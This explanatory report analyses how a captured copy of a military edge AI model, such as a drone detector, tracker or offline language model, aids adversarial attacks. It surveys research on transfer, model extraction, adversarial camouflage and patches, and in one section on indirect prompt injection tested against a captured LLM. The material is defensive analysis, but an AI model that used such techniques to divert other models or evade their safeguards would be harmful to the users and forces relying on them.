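Suppose haze removes half of the adversary's change but doesn't otherwise affect detector A's score. The change of 0.15 that hid the truck in clear air then lowers the score by only 0.15, to 0.05, and A reports the truck. To hide the truck in both clear air and haze, the adversary needs a change of more than 0.20, rather than the more than 0.10 needed for clear air alone.

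Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this problem into a new goal for the search. Instead of maximising the loss for one picture, the adversary maximises its average over many simulated conditions:

maximise the average of L(f(t(x + d)), y) over conditions t.

In this formula t (no longer a label) stands for whatever happens between the object and the model, such as a rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light or camera noise. The formula averages over a random sample of these conditions. Athalye and colleagues used the version with a chosen wrong label, and also limited how different the object would look to a person.

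For a printed object, they also had to simulate the printer's colour errors. They made a plastic turtle patterned to make a public image classifier answer "rifle". In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier answered "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso did less well, with 59 answers of "espresso", 31 other wrong answers and ten correct ones. These were small objects photographed at close range, so the results show that averaging works, but not that it would hide a vehicle from a drone.

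Making a pattern work in a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change. Patterns for simulated three-dimensional objects needed changes about a hundred times as large as those for flat images, by the paper's measure of visible colour difference per pixel. They also produced the chosen error less often, in 83 percent of random views on average, compared with 96 percent for flat images.

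A pattern that works on average can also fail from one angle. Suppose it gives detector A a score of −0.5 from the front, −0.1 from the side and 0.1 from above. The mean is about −0.17, which is below zero, but a drone overhead still reports the truck. A moving drone also captures many frames, so a pattern that works in most of them may still fail if the software needs to detect the truck in only a few to lock on.

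Object detectors examine many overlapping regions of a picture at different scales, and the pattern has to work in every region that contains the tank. NIST therefore considers detectors harder to attack than classifiers, which give a single answer for the whole image.

The weights are useful throughout, because the adversary must compute a new gradient for every simulated condition. The recovered preprocessing code also helps, because it forms the last part of t.

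### Rehearsal in private

An adversary without a copy of the model has to test its patterns on the enemy's drones, which is slow and risks losing a vehicle each time. The results are also hard to interpret, because a drone that flies past may have missed the target for an unrelated reason. Worse, the drone may send back video of the pattern, which the other side can add to its training pictures.

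With a captured copy, the adversary can run thousands of trials on a computer and build only the best design. *Verify Attack*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, describes how an adversary may check an attack once against an offline copy and then use it on many edge devices that run the same model, at a time of its choosing. The defender is unlikely to notice the tests, because they send no queries to any system that the defender controls. The adversary also learns which designs fail, and can avoid risking a column of trucks on a pattern that works in one view out of five.

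Song and colleagues call this benefit an "advantage of time". They were writing about cars. A car's model stays the same until the next software upgrade, so someone who buys the car may have months to study it. Drones may be updated sooner during combat, and an old wreck may hold an outdated version.

A pattern can pass every bench test and still fail in the field if the rehearsal omits or misrepresents field conditions, such as the light. A unit recovered in working order would make rehearsal more realistic because it also contains the camera.

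### Small language models

Some edge models process text instead of pictures. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes a language model for soldiers that runs without a network connection. The company EdgeRunner AI further trained gpt-oss-20b, a public model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The company's software can run models on servers, laptops and phones. It lets a user select a document on the device, ask a question and get an answer with links to the relevant passages.

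The same optimisation principle applies to language models, but the search is different. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An adversary can't change the word "north" by 1 percent, the way they could darken a pixel. The gradient still indicates how to change the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but the resulting numbers usually don't match any word. The weights help the adversary rank possible substitutes, but the adversary still has to test each one, and may also need the sentence to keep its meaning.

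It is also less clear what the adversary should maximise when attacking a language model. A picture of a tank has one right label, but an order can be summarised correctly in many ways. *Position* (2025), a critical essay on the field, argues that attacks and defences for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older image problems, on which progress had already been slow.

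An enemy can get hostile text to the model without touching the device. A soldier might ask for a summary of a captured document, a forwarded message or a saved web page, and the text might contain an instruction meant for the model rather than the reader. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and research has shown in general that such text can divert a model from what its user asked for. A diagram of a company's language-model system by Vassilev, of NIST, includes documents, databases and the web among the places where an attack could enter.

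A captured device would let the adversary test such text before planting it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises most evaluations for using a fixed attack, and notes that defences typically do worse when the attacker can first query the protected system and refine the attack. But identical weights give the adversary less assurance here than they do for a detector, because each device may hold different documents and a different conversation, which are also part of the model's input. A message that works on the captured laptop may fail on one where the user has asked a slightly different question.

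Other files on a captured laptop may be more valuable to an adversary than the weights. The adversary could already download and study the public model from which EdgeRunner 20B was made. The laptop may also contain the developer's standing instructions to the model, which might include what it should refuse and how it should treat outside text. It may also hold the unit's documents and logs of what soldiers asked. The adversary can read the documents and logs without any machine learning, and the force can't undo their loss by installing a new model.

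## How much does a captured copy add to what an adversary could do without it?

An army that has never captured an enemy drone can still prepare an attack on the drone's detector. It can film its own tanks from the air, train a public object detector further on the footage, and design camouflage that fools this surrogate model. A captured copy adds little if such camouflage transfers well to the real detector, but if it transfers badly, the army may need the copy to design camouflage that works at all.

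### Five levels of knowledge

RAND, an American research organisation, measured how much a captured copy adds in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for readers in the US Department of Defense. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a simple image classifier that got 73 percent of its test pictures right, then attacked it five times, each time assuming an adversary with different knowledge. Every attack used the single-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues had tried on handwritten digits.

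| What the adversary has | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and therefore structure | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and structure | 63 points | 10% |
| Structure only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| None of these | 55 points | 18% |

Only the adversary with the weights could attack the classifier directly. The other four had to train a surrogate and rely on attacks against it also working on the classifier. One had both the training data and the structure, so it could repeat the original training and get a close copy. Another had only the data, guessed the structure wrongly, and built a network with half as many hidden layers. A third had only the structure and had to collect its own pictures. The last used its own pictures and also guessed the structure wrongly. When the researchers heavily blurred that adversary's pictures to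 imitate a different camera, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

Having the weights therefore made the attack ten percentage points more effective than having no inside knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues judged that either attack would be enough to disrupt operations. On these figures, a capture mostly saves the adversary the work of collecting and labelling pictures.

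This is an older result from a very easy test, though. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of object. The single-step attack also makes poor use of the weights, because an adversary who has them can recalculate the gradient after every small step. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the weights would help someone who needs a plywood tank to pass for a real one. The RAND researchers warned that results may vary and recommended that the department repeat the exercise on models it actually uses.

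### A less favourable result for surrogates

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced a measure that makes experiments like this easier to compare. Their relative fooling rate divides the damage done by a transferred attack by the damage done by an attack designed on the target itself:

(accuracy without attack − accuracy under the transferred attack) / (accuracy without attack − accuracy under the direct attack).

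Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 trucks. Patterns designed on the detector itself cut that to 10, and patterns designed on a surrogate cut it to 50. The surrogate's relative fooling rate is (90 − 50) / (90 − 10), or 0.5. An identical copy has a rate of 1 by definition, so the gap between the surrogate's rate and 1 roughly measures what a capture adds.

In the RAND experiment, the adversary without any inside knowledge achieved a relative fooling rate of 0.85 (55/65), and the one with the training data and the network's structure achieved 0.97. Hong and colleagues used the same image collection and the same single-step method, but a more accurate network, which got 91 percent of ordinary pictures right. When they trained a second network of the same design from scratch and used it to craft attacks on the first, the relative fooling rate was only 0.17. A stronger attack with ten small steps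 achieved 0.66. On ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 kinds of object, the single-step attack achieved 0.34 and the ten-step attack 0.74.

Part of the gap may arise because Hong and colleagues limited changes to about 3 percent of the brightness scale. Larger changes tend to transfer better, as they did from toy detector A to toy detector B in the previous section. An army that paints its tanks can make larger changes, so the RAND figures may be more realistic than they look. Still, attacks built on a surrogate for a modern network can work much less well than attacks built on a captured copy, even when the adversary has guessed the design correctly.

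### Public backbones

Developers usually build a vision model on a public backbone, which turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its shapes and textures. They then add a few layers that turn those numbers into labels. An adversary who knows which backbone they used can download it and, without knowing anything about the added layers, search for a change to the picture that moves those numbers as far as possible from their original values.

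*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested 352 classifiers built from 21 public backbones, making about 20,000 comparisons between pairs of models. It reports that attacks designed on the backbone alone were nearly as effective as attacks with full access to the target. On average, having the backbone helped an adversary at least as much as knowing everything about how the developers had trained the target without having its weights.

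The attacks also beat a black-box method that queried the target, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers allowed that method only ten queries per picture. Their own review of earlier work puts the usual budget at 1,000 to 100,000 queries.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tried a very similar attack on 18 more recent backbones, with less alarming results. Attacks designed on one backbone rarely worked on another, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the exceptions. Transfer was more likely between two sizes of the same backbone, but still unreliable.

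Most of the disagreement disappears once one asks what the attack has to cross. Arakelyan and colleagues attacked models through the backbone from which they had built them. The discouraging result from Pulfer and colleagues concerns attacks that cross from one backbone to a different one. They also ran a test much closer to the other study's, in which they adapted three backbones to a classification task and attacked the results through the public originals:

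| How the developer adapted the backbone | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|
| Added a final layer and left the backbone unchanged | 0.2–10% |
| Light tuning, which adds small trainable parts and keeps the original weights | 5–16% |
| Retrained all the weights | 76–92% |

Retraining the whole model offered a lot more protection than light tuning, which offered almost none. The results in the last row conflict, however, because Arakelyan and colleagues report that their backbone attack stayed effective even against fully retrained targets. They retrained on collections of about 50,000 pictures or fewer, while Pulfer and colleagues used ImageNet, which has more than a million and probably moved the weights further from the public original. Pulfer and colleagues also kept their changes to the images very faint. The amount of retraining clearly matters, but we can't tell from either study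 how a detector retrained on millions of frames of combat footage would behave.

A lightly adapted detector may therefore be partly exposed before anyone captures a drone. The adversary can still learn from a capture which backbone to download, possibly without extracting the weights. The chip emissions that Horváth and colleagues measured can reveal a network's design, which would narrow the list of candidates even if the weights stayed encrypted. Language models seem to inherit weaknesses in a similar way. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that hostile prompts designed on a public model worked best on models fine-tuned from it.

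### Copying a model by querying it

Someone who can query a model can also train a copy on its answers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the goal of an accurate copy, which gives right answers, from that of a faithful copy, which gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. If a drone's detector mistakes hay bales for trucks, an accurate copy would not make that mistake, so it would not show an adversary that hay bales could serve as cheap decoys. Adversarial examples built on a faithful copy are also more likely to work on the original than those built on a merely accurate one.

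Faithful copies are harder to make. Jagielski and colleagues proved that for some networks, the number of queries needed to make an exact copy grows exponentially with the network's width. Their own method for making exact copies worked on two-layer networks and needed the outputs to many decimal places. Training a copy on the model's answers works for much larger networks, including one that its owner had trained on a billion pictures, but produces only an approximation. This gives an adversary a better surrogate than it could train alone, but a less faithful one than a captured file.

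Networked systems are more exposed to this method than drones in flight. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, considers the models in military command systems, which many users and programs may query. It points out that an adversary could use a working copy to develop and test attacks without touching the real system. In the paper's experiment, a monitor that judged each user separately failed to detect copying spread over many users. However, the model under attack only recognised handwritten digits, and the results don't show whether attacks built on the copy would have worked.

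Querying could also help an adversary who has captured a working unit but can't decrypt its model. The adversary can show the unit any number of pictures on a test bench without the unit's owner keeping count. The unit would therefore still be worth capturing intact even if its weights were perfectly protected, especially if it displays a confidence score beside each object.

### Which other models does a captured copy expose?

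Capturing a drone also puts related models with different weights at risk. A force might run a large model at a command post and a smaller version of it on drones, or compress one model in different ways for two kinds of chip. Hong and colleagues studied the civilian equivalent, in which a company keeps a large model on its server and puts a small related model on customers' phones. They tested 19 pairs of models to measure how much the small one helps someone attack the large one.

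The tests covered the common ways of making a model smaller. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Pruning deletes connections, about half of them in these tests. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the large one's outputs. A developer can also train a compact network separately on the same data.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for attacks on one large network. The last two columns are for an attack that starts from the adversary's model, which the adversary then refines by querying the target up to 4,000 times per picture.

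| Model in the adversary's hands | Relative fooling rate, one step | Relative fooling rate, ten steps | Average queries | Success with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| Quantised version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| Pruned version | 0.90 | 1.00 | 15 | 100% |
| Small network distilled from the target | 0.18 | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
| Same design, trained from scratch | 0.17 | 0.66 | 864 | 82% |
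| Compact design (MobileNetV2), trained separately | 0.21 | 0.72 | 656 | 87% |
| Compact design (SqueezeNet), trained separately | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1,508 | 67% |
| None | – | – | 3,047 | 28% |

A quantised or pruned model serves this purpose almost as well as the original. The toy detector A, for example, had weights of 0.5 for edges, −0.3 for leaves, 0.8 for heat and −0.4 for dust. Rounding them to the nearest quarter gives 0.5, −0.25, 0.75 and −0.5. Every sign is the same, so the adversary would make exactly the same changes to the truck. If pruning deleted the smallest weight, the one for leaves, the adversary would change only the other three measurements, by 0.15 each. That would lower the full detector's score by 0.255, from 0.20 to about −0.06, so it would still miss the truck.

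The distilled network, by contrast, helped about as much as a new network of the same design, which the adversary could have trained itself if it had suitable pictures. Capturing a distilled model would therefore add much less to an attack on the large one, but it would fully expose every other drone that carries the same distilled weights.

Hong and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a related model cuts the number of queries an attack needs by a factor of 10 to 100, and that up to 100 percent of the attack's effect transfers. The query figures matter less in war than online, since an army can't normally send thousands of pictures to the enemy's command post. The relative fooling rates are a better guide to what a captured drone would reveal about a larger model behind the lines, because they involve no queries to the target.

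How much a captured copy helps depends heavily on the manufacturer's process, as two commercial services show. With Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the model on the device was functionally identical to the one on the server, and attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the device model hardly helped. The relative fooling rate was 0.14 at best, and the query attack did slightly worse with the model than without it. The researchers could not calculate gradients directly from Google's compact file format, so they had to use an approximation that weakened the attack. Later work by Zhou and colleagues on converting such files suggests that a determined adversary could do better.

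Attacks still transfer surprisingly well between versions of a network after further training on the same task. Hong and colleagues trained a finished network for another 200 passes through the data and compared versions saved along the way with the original. The relative fooling rate between the new versions and the original fell from 0.82 to 0.54 for the single-step attack, but stayed near 1 for the ten-step attack. In the table from Pulfer and colleagues, full retraining restored most of the accuracy, but their backbones had to learn a new task. Hong's network already did its task well, so there was little for further training to change. A detector that a manufacturer updates with a few weeks of similar footage is probably closer to Hong's case, so a copy captured before the update may remain useful after it.

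### Making related models less alike

The simplest way to keep a small model from exposing a large one is to build it separately, with different data and a different design. Hong and colleagues call this a perfect but uninteresting solution, because the developer has to do everything twice and usually gets a less accurate small model. They looked for a method that takes less work, by modifying the existing small model to make it less similar to the large one.

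The measure of likeness that best predicted transfer compares the two models' gradients for the same picture. It is 1 if the two sets of gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the toy detectors, the gradients follow the weights, so the weights can be compared directly. A and B score about 0.47, mainly because their weights for dust have opposite signs. In the experiments, attacks became clearly harder when the likeness fell below 0.4.

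The defence, which Hong and colleagues named similarity-unpairing, trains the small model a little longer. This training still requires right answers, but it also penalises gradients that resemble the large model's. Applied to the toy detectors, it would be meant to produce a version of A that recognises trucks just as well but relies on a different mix of features.

On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the relative fooling rate of the ten-step attack from 1.00 to 0.09 with hardly any change in accuracy, but that was on a full-size model. When the researchers combined the defence with quantisation, the lowest rate they reached was 0.31. On ImageNet it was 0.91, and accuracy fell by about three points. Pruned models on ImageNet did no better. Hong and colleagues think longer training could improve these figures, but as published, the defence does little to stop a competent attacker on the more realistic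 pictures.

Even a perfect version of this defense would protect only the large model. Drones that share the captured weights would be as exposed as before, unless the force used the same idea to vary the models across its units. An army that recovers wrecks every week could realistically collect several slightly different versions of a model, and Hong and colleagues left open whether an adversary could combine them into a stronger attack.

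### Transfer between object detectors

Most of these measurements come from classifiers. Drones use detectors, and there the evidence is thinner and more contradictory.

*AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterned clothing designed to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. It counts an attack as successful if the detector gives the person the wrong label, reports a confidence of 0.5 or less, or puts the box marking the person in the wrong place. Patterns designed on YOLO-v2, an older model in a popular family of fast detectors, succeeded against it 90 percent of the time. Patterns designed on YOLO-v5, from the same family, succeeded against YOLO-v2 87 percent of the time. In this pairing, having the exact model raised the success rate by only three percentage points.

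Patterns designed on YOLO models succeeded between 4 and 30 percent of the time against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the picture and then examines each one. The lower figure is no better than that of a plain grey pattern, which succeeded about 6 percent of the time. In another comparison, *AdvSerial* reports 79 percent for a pattern designed on YOLO-v2, which is hard to reconcile with this range. Patterns designed on a detector called D-DETR fooled YOLO models about 74 percent of the time, while patterns designed on YOLO models fooled D-DETR between 16 and 62 percent of the time. An adversary may therefore learn more from capturing one product than from capturing its rival.

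Attacks can also transfer poorly between models of the same family. With a pattern designed on YOLO-v2, a small version of YOLO-v8 still found 64 percent of the people, and a small version of YOLO-v12 found 92 percent. An army that based its surrogate on an outdated public detector might gain little from it.

Other recent studies report mixed results for attacks designed without the target's weights. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage patterns on several YOLO designs without access to their weights. The patterns reduced average precision, a standard score for detectors, by a mean of about 0.37 relative to ordinary patterns. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), by contrast,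 patches designed on image classifiers lowered the scores of five detectors by only three to four points each on a similar measure out of 100. Attacks seem to transfer poorly when the surrogate model does a different job from the target.

The adversary can also improve a surrogate. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) varied the training pictures around the patch and raised the success rate against smaller versions of the same detector by about five percentage points. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared patterns designed and tested digitally with patterns designed and tested on physical objects. When designed on Faster R-CNN, the digital patterns lowered other detectors' confidence by an average of 39 percent and the physical ones by 52 percent. Lower confidence does not always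 make a detector miss the object. An army can design and test physical patterns in this way with its own cameras and vehicles.

The detector studies suggest that how much a capture adds depends heavily on how well the adversary could have guessed the detector without it. The exact weights may add a few points if the adversary would have guessed a close relative of the real detector, but they may turn a pattern that does nothing into one that usually works if it would have guessed a different kind. None of these studies used a fielded military detector, so how much a capture would add in practice is unknown.

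### Where a capture adds the most

A captured copy probably adds most when the adversary needs the model to make a specific error, as with a decoy, because attacks that aim for a chosen error seem to transfer less well from other models than attacks that accept any error. Hu and colleagues found that knowing only the network's structure made attacks aimed at a chosen error far more successful. The copy may add less if the model is built on a public backbone, since Arakelyan and colleagues found broadly the same pattern of results for chosen errors as for arbitrary ones.

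Private training data also makes a capture more valuable. An army has plenty of pictures of its own tanks, but it doesn't know what else the enemy showed the model. Its pictures would not reveal, for example, whether the model had learned to associate dust with empty roads or with convoys, which was the difference between toy detectors A and B. Arakelyan and colleagues found that their tuned surrogates worked less well on specialised collections, such as pet breeds and flower types, than on general ones. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that patches designed on low-resolution pictures usually do poorly on high-resolution driving scenes. RAND measured a smaller effect, two points, when it blurred the adversary's pictures, perhaps because the pictures in its study had so little detail to begin with.

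Unusual sensors increase the difficulty for the same reason. Public backbones and detectors mostly learn from ordinary colour photographs. Zhang and colleagues at RAND found very few public radar images that show vehicles in a wider scene, and the best-known collection contains only centred and cropped vehicles. An adversary who wanted to fool Ukraine's Zvook stations would need recordings made with a similar microphone and mirror. A captured station would supply both the equipment and the model.

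The remaining advantage of a captured copy is that an adversary can find out whether an attack works before using it. Arakelyan and colleagues cite work by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool a model the attacker has never had. A crew relying on one pattern therefore can't be sure it will work, even if patterns transfer well on average. Suppose an army has ten candidate patterns, each with an independent 30 percent chance of hiding a truck from the real detector. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent, but without a copy the army can't tell which, so a truck painted with a randomly chosen pattern has only a 30 percent chance of being hidden. An army with a copy can test all ten and use one that works, if there is one. The assumption of independence makes the 97 percent figure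 too high, since patterns designed on the same surrogate tend to fail together.

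## Do these attacks work under field conditions?

A pattern that fools a captured copy on a computer still has to work outdoors, on a real object filmed from a moving drone. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried this with a Jeep and concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

### The Jeep trial

The researchers assumed an adversary who knew everything about three detectors, all of which used the Faster R-CNN design. Two were trained on overhead images of built-up areas, and one on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. When the researchers added the patterns to digital images, the detectors' scores fell to nearly zero.

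They then printed the patterns, fixed them to a Jeep Wrangler and had it filmed from a drone, at heights from ground level to 400 feet (about 120 metres), as it drove through foliage and open desert. At low altitude the patches confused the detectors. Above about 100 feet (30 metres) the Jeep was too small in the picture for the camera to resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. Even in the successful examples from 100 feet, the detectors reported the patched Jeep as two objects instead of one, and a drone that flew at either would still hit it.

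These detectors should have been easy to fool, because two had not been trained on desert scenes, none had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without patches. The attack's failure above 100 feet is therefore stronger evidence against it. However, the researchers tested only one vehicle at one site, and they used flat patches rather than a pattern over the whole body. They described the outdoor results in words and sample images, without a detection rate.

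### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a nearly perfect pattern would not hide a moving vehicle for long. If the pattern works in 99 percent of frames, the detector still finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames a second. They consider this enough for good software to track the vehicle.

According to a note in the report, the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. They probably are not, because successive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and look almost the same. If the pattern fails because of the drone's angle, it will probably fail in the next frame too.

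If the pattern hides the vehicle in 99 percent of frames and errors are independent, the chance that the detector misses the vehicle in every frame of a ten-second video (300 frames) is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If conditions change only once a second, the pattern works or fails for 30 frames at a time. The detector still finds the vehicle in 1 percent of frames on average, but the chance of escaping for the whole ten seconds rises to 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. The pattern then fails about once every 100 seconds, but each failure gives the drone 30 detections in a row.

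Whether an attack works also depends on the software's rules for reacting to detections. Because detectors raise false alarms, a cautious tracker might wait for detections in two successive frames before it reacts. If the attack's failures were independent from frame to frame, two successive detections would take 10,100 frames on average, or 5.6 minutes. If each failure lasted a second, the first one would be enough to make the tracker react.

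The 3.3-second figure is therefore only an illustration, and the real interval could be much longer. Over an hour of surveillance, the detector would almost certainly find the vehicle under either assumption about errors. But a strike drone's final approach may last only ten seconds, and over that period the chance of detection depends heavily on which assumption is correct.

### High surveillance and the last seconds of a strike

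The model receives less of a pattern's detail at longer distances. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view covers about 2 centimetres per pixel at 30 metres, 18 centimetres at 300 metres and 60 centimetres at a kilometre. A tank seven metres long is therefore nearly 400 pixels long at 30 metres, but only about 12 at a kilometre. A painted stripe 10 centimetres wide is five or six pixels wide at 30 metres and about half a pixel at 300.

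Zhang and colleagues compare their trial with a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet watching a target about 250 kilometres away. They estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, which rules out moving vehicles. An army might paint a pattern that large around a fixed site, but it could not choose the enemy's viewing angle. A zoom lens would restore some detail, but the army would then have to guess the zoom as well.

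A strike drone gets close enough to its target to resolve a small pattern, but perhaps too late for the pattern to matter. Some modules used in Ukraine can lock onto a vehicle from up to a kilometre away, where an ordinary camera can't make out the paintwork. A drone flying at, for example, 30 metres a second has one second of flight left when it is 30 metres from the vehicle. If the pattern broke the lock then, the drone might still hit the vehicle by flying straight on.

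A pattern has a better chance against a drone that chooses its target at close range, because the drone has no earlier lock and depends on its detector's output in the last part of the flight. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, for example, was to pick its exact target only on arrival.

### Camouflage seen from the air

Newer studies camouflage the whole vehicle or person instead of adding a patch. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) digitally repaints cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand. The US Army Research Laboratory funded and took part in the work. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) covers a car with camouflage in a driving simulator. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) designs clothing to hide people from drones,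 with military use in mind. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, also deals with clothing.

In every result in the table, the adversary knew the detector's weights. Scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, except those from Yan and colleagues. They measured the attack success rate, which they defined as the share of cases in which the detector missed the person.

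| Study | Known detector | View | Edited or simulated images | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three Faster R-CNN models | Drone up to 120 m high | Score fell to nearly 0 | Full-size Jeep; no effect above about 30 m |
| Fang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Straight down, 12.5 cm per pixel | Score fell from 98 to 18–28 | Projection onto 3D-printed model cars; lower confidence, no rate given |
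| Liang and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 5–15 m away | Score fell from 82 to 3 | Printed pattern on a 1:24 model car; weaker than in simulation |
| Yan and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Low angles, as from a drone | 93% success | Printed clothes filmed by a drone; rates only in a chart, no distances |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage* | YOLOv10 | Computer-generated people | Score fell from 59–70 to 26–29 | None |

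Only the Jeep trial and the clothing test by Yan and colleagues used full-size objects outdoors, and only the Jeep trial gives a distance. A projector can show a pattern on a small white model in much purer colours than paint could produce on a dirty truck. Liang and colleagues used a model car about 20 centimetres long, so a photograph of it can match the apparent size of a distant car, but not the haze or camera shake that come with real distance.

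The aerial photographs suggest that the 100-foot limit in the Jeep trial may not apply to every kind of camouflage. At 12.5 centimetres per pixel, a car is only about 36 pixels long, roughly the length it would appear at 200 metres to the camera in the earlier example. The repainting still worked, probably because it changed the colour and shading of the whole car rather than adding fine detail. Ordinary camouflage may account for part of the drop, since the method also makes cars look like trees, grass or buildings. One version matches each car to the ground next to it, so the owner would have to repaint the car whenever it moved. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model the car's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint.

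The camouflage on the simulated car failed mainly at low angles. Liang and colleagues measured a score of 12.5 at ground level, partly because the uncovered tyres made the car easier to detect, and zero from 15 degrees upwards. A drone that descended to a low angle could therefore detect the car in many consecutive frames, and the 3.3-second calculation leaves out this kind of dependence between frames. Weather and lighting mattered less. The score stayed below 3 in simulated night, fog and rain, and was highest in bright noon light, at about 5.

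The same studies also tested their camouflage on detectors it was not designed to fool. In one set of tests, the car that scored 2 on the known detector scored 6 to 28 on five others. The clothing from Yan and colleagues succeeded 40 to 96 percent of the time on seven other detectors, and on two of these it did slightly better than on the detector whose weights the researchers had used. In these digital tests, knowing the weights often helped but was not essential. There are too few outdoor tests to tell whether this also holds in the field.

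The patterns also depend on their colours. When the Fraunhofer researchers kept a pattern's shapes but replaced its colours, most of the effect disappeared, and the pattern tolerated only limited changes to a single colour. Mud, dust and fading dye might therefore weaken such a pattern, though the researchers did not test them. They state explicitly that they do not claim the patterns would hide anyone in the physical world.

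### Drones that follow a target

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a printed pattern can affect a finished product in flight. The researchers attacked drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. The drone's tracker draws a box around the person, and the drone flies closer when the box shrinks, because a smaller box normally means that the person has moved away. The researchers carried umbrellas printed with patterns that made the box shrink onto part of the umbrella, so the drone kept approaching.

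In the first set of trials, the researchers knew the weights of the four tracking models. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, until the tracking box returned to its original size. The trials started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. Two patterns, designed to keep working as the drone approached, brought it within half a metre every time, while the others never did. The researchers also report success rates of 86 to 100 percent for bringing the drone within 9 or 6 metres, but these are weaker evidence because some trials started inside the 9-metre limit.

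The second set used real flights and three commercial drones whose models the researchers did not know. Each drone made ten flights:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three; never crashed |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in six flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in eight flights |

Each drone made only ten flights, and six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, and its pattern looks somewhat like a standing person. The patterns that had brought the hand-carried drone within half a metre were more specific to the model they were designed for. In digital tests on other public models, they scored 4 percent on average, against 13 percent for patterns made without the same refinement, such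 as the human-shaped one. These scores average the success rate over stricter and looser definitions of success. An adversary with the weights could therefore use a stronger type of pattern, but one without them could still affect some products.

Xie and colleagues designed the patterns for short distances, under 20 metres, though separate recordings with a high-resolution phone camera suggest that they might work at 30 or 40. Such a range could be useful against a small reconnaissance drone that follows a soldier. The researchers drew the Mini 4 Pro close enough to shoot a net at it, and an army that captured a drone this way would gain another unit to study.

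The results are less encouraging for the target of a strike drone, because the drone is already trying to close the distance. They show that a pattern can disturb a tracker after the operator has set the lock, but the tracker stayed on the umbrella, and the target was the person under it. To escape a strike drone, a crew would have to move the lock onto something else or break it early enough for the drone to miss, and these trials tested neither.

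### A sensor without a camera

Some counter-drone systems pick up a drone's radio signals, turn them into an image and run an object detector on it. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues transmitted an extra signal alongside a drone's own to hide the drone from five such detectors. They tested the attack in an office, with the drone switched on but not flying, at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the antenna.

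The detectors missed less than 10 percent of the drone's transmissions without the extra signal and between 72 and 100 percent with it. In most tests with the signal, they missed all or nearly all of them. They still found most transmissions from other drones. The researchers had designed the signal using surrogate models trained on separate recordings, although the surrogates included the same five detector designs.

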